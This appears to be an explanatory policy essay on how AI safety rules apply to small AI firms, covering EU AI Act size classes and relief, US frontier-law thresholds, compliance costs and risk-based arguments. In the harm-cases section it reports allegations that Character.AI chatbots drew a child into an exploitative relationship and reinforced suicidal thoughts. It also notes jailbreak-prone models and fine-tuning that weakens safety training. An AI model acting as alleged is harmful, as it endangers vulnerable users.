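# Small AI firms and safety norms: what they can follow, what they can shape, and whether the norms reach them

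## What counts as a small AI firm and what safety norms ask of it

AI safety norms are shared expectations about how companies should build, test and sell artificial intelligence. They range from voluntary public promises to laws enforced with fines. Much of the effort behind them has focused on a few very large developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train the most capable models and can pay people to study what those models might do. Thousands of smaller companies also train models, adapt them or sell products that run on them. Governments, trade associations and researchers disagree about how much of the same safety work to expect from these companies, and part of the disagreement is about what "small" means.

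### Staff, revenue and computing power

An AI firm can be small in staff, revenue or the computing power it uses, and a firm that is small by one measure is often not small by another. Lovable, which sells a tool for building software from plain-language instructions, had 146 employees and more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its running subscriptions) in March 2026, according to *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). It had 45 employees in July 2025. A firm of a hundred people can run a product with millions of users, and a fault in that product may affect all of them.

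A company can have few employees and a lot of money before it sells much. Discovery Loop, former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's new startup, has hired 43 people and raised $1.2 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page.

A firm with few employees can still use a lot of computing power to train a model. The startup Arcee AI had about 30 people when it released Trinity Large, a language model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Data Phoenix's *Arcee AI released a 400B parameter open source Llama 4 Maverick challenger*. Trinity Large uses 13 billion of those parameters at a time and trained on 17 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, according to Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which gives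 about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about an eighth of the level at which EU law presumes that a model is among the most advanced, and thirteen times the level at which EU guidance starts to treat a model as general-purpose, meaning able to do many different tasks.

The EU has the most explicit size classes, and its main AI law, the AI Act, relies on them. They also matter outside Europe, because the Act covers companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based. The first three classes below are the small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), and their limits come from the European Commission's *SME definition*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the limits for small mid-caps, a class the EU added to the Act in July 2026. The company counts come from EUbusiness and are based on staff numbers alone.

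| Class | Staff | Yearly turnover | or balance sheet | Companies in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | fewer than 10 | up to €2 million | up to €2 million | 24.2 million |
| Small | fewer than 50 | up to €10 million | up to €10 million | 1.4 million |
| Medium-sized | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million | 211,000 |
| Small mid-cap | fewer than 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million | about 38,000 |

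Only about 5,400 companies in the EU are larger than this. Lawmakers added the mid-cap class because companies that outgrew SME status immediately faced the rules for large enterprises, while their administrative difficulties stayed much the same, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. In November 2026 the European Parliament approved a wider mid-cap class for other EU laws, covering companies with fewer than 1,000 staff and up to €200 million in turnover, according to its *Plenary round-up* (2026). The member states' governments still have to adopt it, and the AI Act keeps the lower limits.

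A company has to meet the staff limit but only one of the two financial limits, on turnover and balance sheet. A startup with 43 employees, a billion dollars in the bank and almost no sales therefore counts as a small enterprise, unless it belongs to a larger group whose figures are counted with its own. Lovable has the headcount of a medium-sized enterprise, but its revenue is more than twice the mid-cap ceiling, so it would qualify for relief only if its balance sheet were small enough. Legal size is therefore a poor guide to whether a company can do safety work. A better working definition of a small firm is an AI company without the staff or money for a dedicated safety department. Discovery Loop could afford such a department now, although most firms with 43 employees could not.

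### Who can test and change what

A firm's position in the supply chain limits it as much as its size does. A developer trains its own model. A downstream developer adapts another company's model or builds a product on it. A deployer uses another company's AI system in its own work, such as an employer that buys software to sort job applications. One company can hold several of these roles.

The developer knows the most about the model and has the most control over it. It knows what went into the training data, can test the model at every stage, and can retrain it or decline to release it. A developer gives up much of that control when it publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It cannot recall the copies, and it can see little of what other people do with them.

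Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, put the number of downstream developers in the thousands, from individuals to multinationals. They count only those who modify a model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data). How much a firm can learn about a model depends on how it gets the model. Many firms use an API, an interface through which they send requests to a model that stays on the supplier's servers. They can test the answers, rewrite the instructions, filter the outputs and change supplier, but they cannot inspect the parameters or the training data. A firm that downloads an open-weight model can examine and alter far more, and Williams and colleagues think it may be better able to find and fix risks that its own changes create.

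A small firm could create such risks without intending to or noticing. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened the safety training of both open models and models behind an API. They also concede that there were few confirmed cases of real harm from downstream changes when they wrote, perhaps because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular modification.

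EU law tries to make up for the missing knowledge by requiring companies that offer general-purpose models to document them for downstream firms. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these duties, the documents must cover the model's intended tasks, its technical design, the tools it needs and the kind of data used to develop it. A firm that builds on an open-weight model may not get these documents, because a free and open-source licence can exempt the supplier. The exemption applies only if the supplier publishes the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use, so the firm still has some information to work from.

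The AI Act requires more when a firm's product is a high-risk system, its term for AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment or credit scoring. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the firm and its model supplier to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. If a firm turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, warn of known failures and allow access for testing. These duties don't apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be converted to high-risk use, and a small customer lacks the bargaining power to change that wording.

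Deployers have the least control over the AI system itself but the most over how it is used. They choose its task, decide what data it can access and keep a person in charge of the result. Some firms become deployers without deciding to, because their staff start using AI tools on their own. A 2024 report by Microsoft and LinkedIn found that 78 percent of people who used AI at work brought their own tools, without their employer's clearance or guidance. The share was slightly higher in small and medium-sized companies, at 80 percent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites these figures in a guide for organisations with few resources and advises them to write an acceptable use policy before attempting anything larger.

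### Two invented firms

Two fictional companies show how the same norm can affect firms differently. The first, a hiring-software firm, has 12 people and €2 million in yearly revenue. Its product ranks job applicants for employers and runs on another company's model through an API. Its revenue is low enough for the micro class, but its headcount makes it a small enterprise. The firm is a downstream developer, its customers are deployers, and its product is a high-risk system because it is used in recruitment.

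The small model lab has 40 people, trains its own language model and releases the weights for anyone to use. Arcee is a real company much like it. If the lab's training run were as large as Arcee's, the lab would have to meet the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models, though its open release would exempt it from some of them. The run would be too small to trigger the presumption that brings heavier duties. The lab can test nearly anything about its model before release but has almost no control over it afterwards. The hiring-software firm, by contrast, knows little about the model it rents but can change or switch off its own product at any time.

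### From promise to law

Safety norms can be roughly ranked by legal force. Voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges a company to make, rank lowest. The best-known examples are the large laboratories' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set out how a developer tests its models for severe risks and what it does when a model fails a test. The small model lab could publish its own framework next week, but nobody could make it do so.

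The next level up is a code of practice, a written set of measures that a company can sign to show that it meets a law. The EU has one for general-purpose models. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign has to persuade the European Commission that its own methods are adequate, and preparing that case takes legal work.

A technical standard is a specification, agreed in a standards body, that people can use to check a product or an organisation. Standards are voluntary too, though in the EU a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. Law is the most binding kind of norm. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching them since August 2026. The Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment begin on 2 December 2027.

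That last date is sixteen months later than lawmakers first planned, in large part because the standards for high-risk systems came late. A law of this kind sets goals, such as accuracy or human oversight, and standards spell out how a company can meet them. The European Union acknowledges in the 2026 regulation that the late standards, together with delays in setting up national authorities, made compliance more burdensome than expected. Missing standards hurt the hiring-software firm more than a large company, which can pay specialists to work out from the statute what to do.

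### What the norms demand

The norms differ in legal force but tend to call for the same tasks: risk assessment, testing, documentation, monitoring, incident reporting and outside review. CSET observes that most published guidance is presented as suitable for any organisation but written as if every organisation had abundant resources. CSET's own advice is for firms that adopt AI rather than build it, but much of what it describes also applies to small developers.

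Risk assessment means working out, before release, what could go wrong, for whom and how badly. A frontier developer, which trains models at or near the highest level of capability, can give this work to a team with specialists in biology, computer security and law. At a small firm, it goes to someone who already has other duties. CSET expects one existing leader to take on AI oversight along with risk management, compliance and ethics, and recommends that the firm at least make clear who that person is. The hiring-software firm does have less to assess, because it only needs to ask how a ranking of applicants might treat some of them unfairly, not what a model could do in anyone's hands.

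Computing power matters for testing. For the most advanced models, the European Commission expects evaluation with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Large developers have the staff and hardware for this, but the small model lab must fund both from the budget for training its next model. The hiring-software firm could not test the underlying model thoroughly even with more money, because it sees only the model's answers. It can, however, run its own product on realistic applications and look for bias in the rankings. This is close to CSET's advice that a firm read how the supplier tested the system, then check the supplier's claims under realistic and stressed conditions, with outside experts if it can get them.

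Documentation requires time more than equipment. The technical file for a general-purpose model covers its architecture, training process, training and testing data, computing resources and energy use. The provider must keep the file current for as long as the model is in use. A large company has lawyers and technical writers for this, but in a team of 12 the engineers write it themselves, which is slow, although they already know the answers.

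After release, a firm has to monitor its system for harm, record any incidents and, where the law requires it, report them promptly to the authorities. Large developers have engineers on call and lawyers who can judge whether an event is serious enough to report. Small firms have other advantages, and CSET lists four: they deal with customers and staff more directly, their leaders can see the whole operation, they respond faster to complaints, and they can change how they work more easily. If an employer rings the hiring-software firm to say that the tool has rejected every applicant over fifty, the person who answers may be the one who can fix it. CSET infers these advantages from the firms' small size and offers no measurements. The argument also weakens as the number of users grows, and a company like Lovable has few staff and a great many customers. The small model lab will never meet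 most of the people who run its model, and it may learn of misuse from the newspapers.

Outside review is the hardest of these tasks for a small firm. Large companies can set up review boards and pay auditors. CSET considers an independent board infeasible for a small or medium-sized company and suggests using contractors or academic partners for some independent oversight. The hiring-software firm might find a university group willing to examine its rankings for bias. Anyone can study the lab's model because it is open, but the lab can't count on someone doing so.

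### Four views

There are four main views on what to ask of firms like these. Some people want lighter rules because of the burden on small firms. In *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), the trade association ACT reports its members' concern that the AI Act's high-risk duties are disproportionate for small companies. Others want duties to depend on risk rather than size, since an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects loses the same job whether 12 people built it or 12,000. A third group would keep the safety tasks but make them cheaper through shared tests, tools and templates. A fourth would rely on customers, investors and insurers, who can ask for evidence of safe practice before they sign a contract. These views overlap, and a government could combine them. Their supporters often disagree about facts: how much safety work costs a small team,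 whether small firms have any say in writing the norms, and whether voluntary norms reach companies beyond the largest developers.

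## The case for lighter rules for small firms

Startup associations, founders and some investors argue that safety rules cost small firms far more, relative to their means, than they cost large ones. The associations include ACT, which lobbies for small technology companies; Engine, an American advocacy group for startups; and the American Innovators Network, which says it wants a voice for "little tech". Some of these groups want concessions for small firms only, while others want lighter rules for everyone.

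### A fixed cost on a small revenue

Much safety work costs about the same however many customers a product has. The technical file for a system sold to 30 employers takes about as long to write as the file for one sold to 30,000. A fixed cost like this takes a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. If compliance for one high-risk product costs €200,000, that is 10 percent of yearly revenue for the hiring-software firm, which earns €2 million, and 0.01 percent for a company that earns €2 billion.

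The €200,000 figure is illustrative but plausible. ACT cites European Commission impact assessments that put the cost of compliance for a single high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros. A later section examines the basis for that estimate. Such a sum would be an even greater burden for younger companies. Jung and Lindfors, in *Startups and AI policy*, written for Engine in about 2023, say that the average seed-stage startup (one living on its first outside investment) has around $655,000 a year. Spending $200,000 on compliance would take nearly a third of that, and would exceed the $150,000 they give as the upper end of average base salaries for AI developers.

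The simple ratio exaggerates the gap somewhat. A large company usually sells more than one product, and with 50 high-risk products it would pay €10 million, or 0.5 percent of its revenue, which is still a twentieth of the small firm's share. Some costs also grow with use. A company with millions of users needs more people to handle complaints than one with a few hundred, so that cost takes a similar share of revenue at any size.

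A small firm has to comply with EU rules before it can sell a high-risk system there, so it must fund compliance from investors or other sales before the system earns anything. If a founder expects a product to make €150,000 in profit over its lifetime, not counting compliance, and compliance costs €200,000, the founder will not build it, though a large company might if it can sell the same tool to more customers.

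Legal costs can multiply when each jurisdiction has its own law. Josh Schwartz, head of the startup Phaselaw, said at an Axios roundtable in New York, sponsored by the American Innovators Network, that it was nearly impossible for an organisation to comply with every privacy law that applied to it. If ten states each had a rule that required $20,000 of legal work, a firm would spend $200,000 before making any changes to its product.

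### Entrenchment and the GDPR

Many of the same people believe that rules also shield large companies from competition. Dmitri Mirakyan, co-founder of the startup Creed, told the roundtable that he saw many attempts to raise barriers to entry through regulation. Jung and Lindfors warn that mandatory certification or licensing could create "regulatory moats" around established companies. Firms that can't pay the fixed cost of compliance leave the market or never enter it, and their customers go to companies that can.

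These are predictions from people with a stake in the outcome. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows a rough test because it has applied to companies of nearly every size since May 2018 and makes few concessions to small ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked how more than 27,000 websites used outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and similar tools. In the week after enforcement began, use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

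Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues found a larger effect on apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that half as many new ones arrived in the quarters after it took effect.

So a broad rule can reduce the number of small suppliers, at least for a while, but it is less clear how much of this would carry over to AI safety rules. The GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which many apps and advertising tools relied on, and lawmakers may have been content to lose some of the products that disappeared. The number of apps is also a poor measure of how many people used them.

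The website study suggests a further problem with exemptions. Website owners themselves chose to drop suppliers, perhaps because each extra one added legal risk. Lighter rules for small suppliers would not have helped them much if website owners still thought the large ones safer. An employer might likewise be wary of hiring software from a firm that the law had excused from testing it.

### Relief in EU law

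The AI Act contained concessions for SMEs from the start, and the 2026 regulation extended several of them to small mid-caps. The regulation passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July 2026. Orrick lists four measures that now cover both groups of firms: simpler documentation, scaled quality management, priority in regulatory sandboxes and lower maximum fines.

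The simpler documentation is a shorter form for a high-risk system's technical file. Notified bodies, the outside assessors that approve certain products, must accept it. The law firm DLA Piper stresses in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the format is more proportionate but the substantive standard is no lower. The hiring-software firm would therefore save drafting time but still have to do all the testing. It would gain nothing from the rule about notified bodies, because providers of recruitment tools assess their own systems.

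Quality management means the written procedures a firm uses to control design, testing and record-keeping. A provider may now scale these procedures to its size, as long as they stay rigorous enough to ensure compliance. A team of 12 can presumably manage with a few pages, where a large company needs a manual and a department to maintain it.

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a firm develops and tests a product under a regulator's supervision. Every member state must set one up by 2 August 2027, which leaves the hiring-software firm four months to use it before its main duties begin. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may also open an EU-wide sandbox with priority for smaller companies. According to DLA Piper, this would cover only systems within the Office's remit, mainly products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The hiring-software firm rents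 its model, so it would probably have to rely on a national sandbox. The small model lab could apply to the EU-wide sandbox if it sold an application built on its own model.

The concession on fines is worth the most on paper. The AI Act caps fines for breaching most high-risk duties at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to smaller companies. The hiring-software firm therefore faces a maximum fine of €60,000. Under the rule for large companies, the maximum would be €15 million, more than seven years of the firm's revenue.

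A maximum fine below the cost of compliance also weakens the incentive to comply. If compliance costs €200,000 and the largest possible fine is €60,000, a firm that looked only at fines would save money by ignoring the duties. But regulators can order a product off the market, and that threat probably matters more to a company with one product.

The regulation eased some duties for companies of every size. Firms must still take steps to make sure their staff understand the AI they use, but they no longer have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Another change makes safety work easier by giving firms a clearer legal basis for processing sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. The hiring-software firm could use this to check whether its rankings disadvantage some groups, a check that ACT says was legally difficult before.

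The most visible change, the delay to the high-risk duties, also applies to firms of every size. The delay lasts until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts, and ends sooner for recruitment tools.

ACT welcomed most of this but published a list of what it did not get. It had asked for templates and practical tools and got mainly changes to the legal text. Lawmakers did not change the duties for general-purpose models, so small labs that build them got no extra time. ACT also complains that the entry terms for the EU sandbox are still unsettled, that there are too few notified bodies for the coming assessments, and that companies still lack a single clear answer on how the AI Act fits with the GDPR and the EU's law on online platforms.

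### Size thresholds in American law

American states have mostly protected small firms by leaving them out of frontier safety laws. California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

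A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has few duties. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

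A developer above the threshold must also write, publish and follow a safety framework and review it every year. It must summarise its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to these large developers.

New York and Illinois have copied much of this. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue but will also require large developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. These audits are the costliest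 outside check in the three laws, and they apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

None of these laws would apply to either of the two invented firms. The hiring-software firm trains no general model, and the small model lab would need about 77 times as much computing power as Arcee used for Trinity Large to reach the computing threshold. Nearly all small firms fall below that threshold, so the revenue threshold makes no difference to them.

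The revenue threshold matters for a company that has raised a lot of money but has little revenue. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at 40 percent efficiency, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A startup that had raised $1.2 billion, as Discovery Loop has, could afford that before it sold anything. California would then require it to publish basic facts about its model and report incidents, but not to have a safety framework, however capable the model was.

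The $500 million threshold was partly a political compromise. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that the bill originally set it at $100 million, and that raising it was one of several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Another change removed a requirement for independent audits. The final law includes findings that legislation should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and more legislation may then be needed.

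California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek already present a difficult case. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) noted that the company's latest models fell below the computing threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models.

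Congress has considered several ways to decide which rules apply to which AI developers, but none had become law by early December 2026. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from earlier that year, would have exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, even one that trained a frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that no state law has such a revenue floor. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, dropped the floor for basic duties and combined revenue with spending on AI for the higher tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

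| Law or bill | Who has basic duties | Who has heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | those with revenue above $500 million |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | the same, if revenue exceeds $50 million | largely as in the state laws |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, whatever their revenue | large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years; very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

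Under the July version, every frontier developer would publish a transparency report on each new model, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Only large developers would need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and only very large ones would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess them continuously. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said the bill recognised that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A startup with plenty of capital but no sales would fall outside the large tier, because that tier requires both revenue and spending.

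By December the three main proposals were a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares their powers in detail and mentions no exemption for small firms in any of them. All three target advanced models, so most small firms would probably fall outside them. For a small developer that did fall inside, the MONITOR Act could be the most burdensome, because the developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement comes close to the licensing that Jung and Lindfors warned about.

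The entrenchment argument is weak against the state laws because their heavier duties fall on OpenAI, not on its smaller rivals. Those rivals may well suspect a market leader of protecting its position when it supports regulation, and OpenAI has endorsed the three-state framework as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The argument is stronger against the EU's high-risk duties, which apply to a firm of 12 people as well as to a multinational.

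Rules that exempt small firms can still affect them. Jung and Lindfors observe that startups that build on other companies' models are exposed to price rises, access limits and regulation of those models' developers. If a new audit led the hiring-software firm's supplier to raise its prices or delay a model, the firm would have to pay more or wait longer, even though it had no duty of its own.

### Cliffs and delays

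At any threshold, a little growth brings a lot of new obligation. The jump is large in the EU's rule on fines. A company with 700 staff, €150 million in turnover and a balance sheet above the mid-cap limit faces a maximum fine of €4.5 million, or 3 percent of turnover. If its turnover rises by one euro, it stops being a mid-cap and the maximum becomes €15 million. A company near the threshold has a reason to delay hiring or hold back sales, though EU rules soften this for SMEs, which lose their status only after exceeding the limits two years running.

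Crossing a threshold burdens a company less when the threshold is high compared with the cost of complying. If a safety framework cost $2 million a year, a developer that had just passed California's $500 million revenue threshold would spend 0.4 percent of its revenue on it. At a threshold of $10 million, the same duty would take 20 percent. Lawmakers can therefore ease the burden on growing companies by setting the threshold high, but this exempts more companies that could afford the work. The FRONTIER Act's tiers are a compromise that adds duties in steps as a company grows.

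Unlike advocates who want more thresholds, Jung and Lindfors distrust them altogether. They argue that if lawmakers feel the need to exempt small companies from a rule, the rule is probably too heavy and the exemption is a "crutch" for it. A startup that outgrows its exemption has to adopt practices that today's large companies took up only much later in their own development. Jung and Lindfors are lukewarm about sandboxes for a similar reason. A startup eventually has to leave the sandbox and sell under the ordinary rules, and many will never enter one because their investors are in a hurry or their product is unsuitable.

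Supporters of lighter rules would rather begin with existing laws against discrimination and deception, and add safe harbours, which give legal protection to firms that follow recognised good practice. The existing laws partly address the worry that lighter AI rules would leave people unprotected. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law even if software did the sorting. But such laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved. Testing before release is meant to catch the fault earlier. People who want duties to depend on risk also point out that a small firm's faults can do as much damage to each person affected as a large firm's.

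Delay provides less relief than it seems to because, as ACT acknowledges, a later deadline does not lower the cost of compliance when it comes. If the hiring-software firm can put off spending €200,000 for 16 months, and its cost of capital is 10 percent a year, the delay is worth about €24,000. It could be worth more if the firm grows in the meantime, since doubling its sales would reduce the expense from 10 percent of revenue to 5. It could also be worth more if the missing technical standards arrive in time and spare the firm from working out the law for itself, but neither the growth nor the timing of the standards is certain.

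The delay may even favour established companies. Orrick explains that a high-risk system on the EU market before December 2027 comes under the new duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.) A company that already sells hiring software can keep selling the same version without paying the €200,000, while a startup that launches a rival product in 2028 has to pay from the beginning. AI products change often, so many will lose this protection quickly, but startup associations usually complain about this kind of advantage for incumbents.

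### Who pays the advocates

Some of the money behind these campaigns comes from larger companies. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of ACT's funding. The American Innovators Network has had backing from Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that popularised the phrase "Little Tech" in a 2024 manifesto. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many small companies but has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, so its interests only partly overlap with those of a 12-person firm.

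The argument about fixed costs is still correct regardless of who makes it, but who would benefit depends on the particular request. Only companies below the mid-cap limits can use the simplified technical file. The postponement of the high-risk duties, which ACT counts among its gains, applies to companies of every size. ACT also regrets that lawmakers gave no relief on general-purpose models. Unless that relief were limited by size, it would help Google and OpenAI as well as small labs.

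Advocates of broad relief can reply that narrow relief brings back the cliffs, and that a rule simple enough for a small firm is better for everyone. This is fair where a duty is mostly paperwork. It is less convincing for costly work such as adversarial testing, because a lighter rule for everyone would let large developers skip work they can easily afford. The arithmetic supports reducing the burden on the hiring-software firm, but not on a company that would spend 0.01 percent of its revenue on the same duty.

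## The case for duties that follow risk, not size

The cost of safety work depends partly on a firm's size, but the harm its product can do depends on the product's capabilities, what people use it for, who those users are and how many there are. Headcount measures none of these. Suppose the hiring-software firm has 30 customers, each customer receives 1,000 applications a year, and the software wrongly rejects 2 percent of them. This 12-person firm's software would wrongly reject 600 applicants a year, while a multinational with the same error rate and 5,000 applicants of its own would wrongly reject 100.

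The number of users also affects whether a duty is worth its cost. If €200,000 of testing prevented all 600 wrongful rejections in a year, each would cost about €333 to prevent. If the firm had only two customers, it would wrongly reject 40 people, and each rejection would cost €5,000 to prevent. Supporters of risk-based duties can therefore accept a lighter rule for a product that few people use, but not for a widely used product made by a firm with a small staff.

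Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* argues against laws that single out models by the computing power used to train them. A small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large general one, or more, so the article recommends that regulators consider the proposed use and whether the training data suit it. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, focuses more on deliberate misuse and argues that protecting only the largest models leaves serious security holes.

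### Cases of harm

Character.AI offers chatbots that play characters, from cartoon figures to self-described therapists and doctors. In 2024 a wrongful-death lawsuit alleged that the chatbots drew a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his suicide. Several states then investigated and identified potential breaches of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

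Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Two days later, state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. Their notice cited more than 20 million monthly users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general then secured a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale of users' chats and personal data. A coalition of 42 attorneys general still opposed the company's plan to auction the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts on 1 December, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). More than 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors.

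The lawsuit's claims are allegations. Character.AI was a startup and not one of the largest developers, though with 20 million monthly users it was not small in every sense, and the states' concern was with those users. The bankruptcy also showed that a voluntary safety measure may not outlast the company that adopted it. Character.AI had chosen to restrict minors' access to some features, and the states objected that a buyer could reverse this. This risk is probably greater at young companies, because they fail more often.

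Image generators need even fewer resources. DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs, used a variant of a lightweight image model that runs on widely available hardware. Puri notes that copies still circulate and contribute to sexual extortion. A law limited to companies with large training runs or large revenues would not have covered DeepNude.

Puri also estimated the computing power needed for other kinds of abuse, including disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and targeted phishing. He broke historical cases into tasks, such as writing posts or cloning a voice, and measured what small open models needed to do each one. Ten V100s, an older Nvidia chip, would have been enough for any of the campaigns, and a buyer could get them second-hand for thousands of dollars. This assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters do the work well enough, which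 Puri concedes is not fully proven. The estimate covers what criminals would need, not what most small AI firms do, so it is relevant to the firms mainly because criminals could use the tools they release.

### Moonshot and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Beijing startup Moonshot AI is a harder case, because it builds open-weight models that rival those of the leading American companies. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro after cutting cyberattack material from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports how models scored on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 81 percent for the released version and 33.3 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3. The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

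Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's basic training on text. The model's hacking score more than doubled without a new base model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the practice environments but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before, so the restraint may not have been purely voluntary.

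Removing knowledge from an open-weight model probably lasts longer than training it to refuse, since users can train the refusals away. But DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so anyone who wanted more hacking skill than Moonshot was willing to release could download that model instead.

Moonshot had just over 300 employees in March 2026, according to a magazine profile (Liu, 2026). Its annual recurring revenue reached $300 million in June (Stanciuc, 2026), and a later funding round valued it at $50 billion (Kitson, 2026). A company worth that much can pay for a safety department, so Moonshot is not a small firm in the sense used here. Its example shows that a few hundred people with plenty of capital can build a model close to the frontier, but it doesn't show that 12 or 40 people can.

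Smaller firms can still use what Moonshot builds. K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so a firm would need about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. At $2 per chip per hour, renting those chips for a week would cost roughly $6,000. The hiring-software firm could afford that, and it could alter the model in ways that Moonshot would never see.

### Four ways to decide whom a duty covers

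Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the usual test in frontier laws. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, called it the most suitable measure then available because it is quantifiable and correlates with a model's abilities and risks. They proposed using it to pick out models for closer scrutiny, not to decide which models are dangerous.

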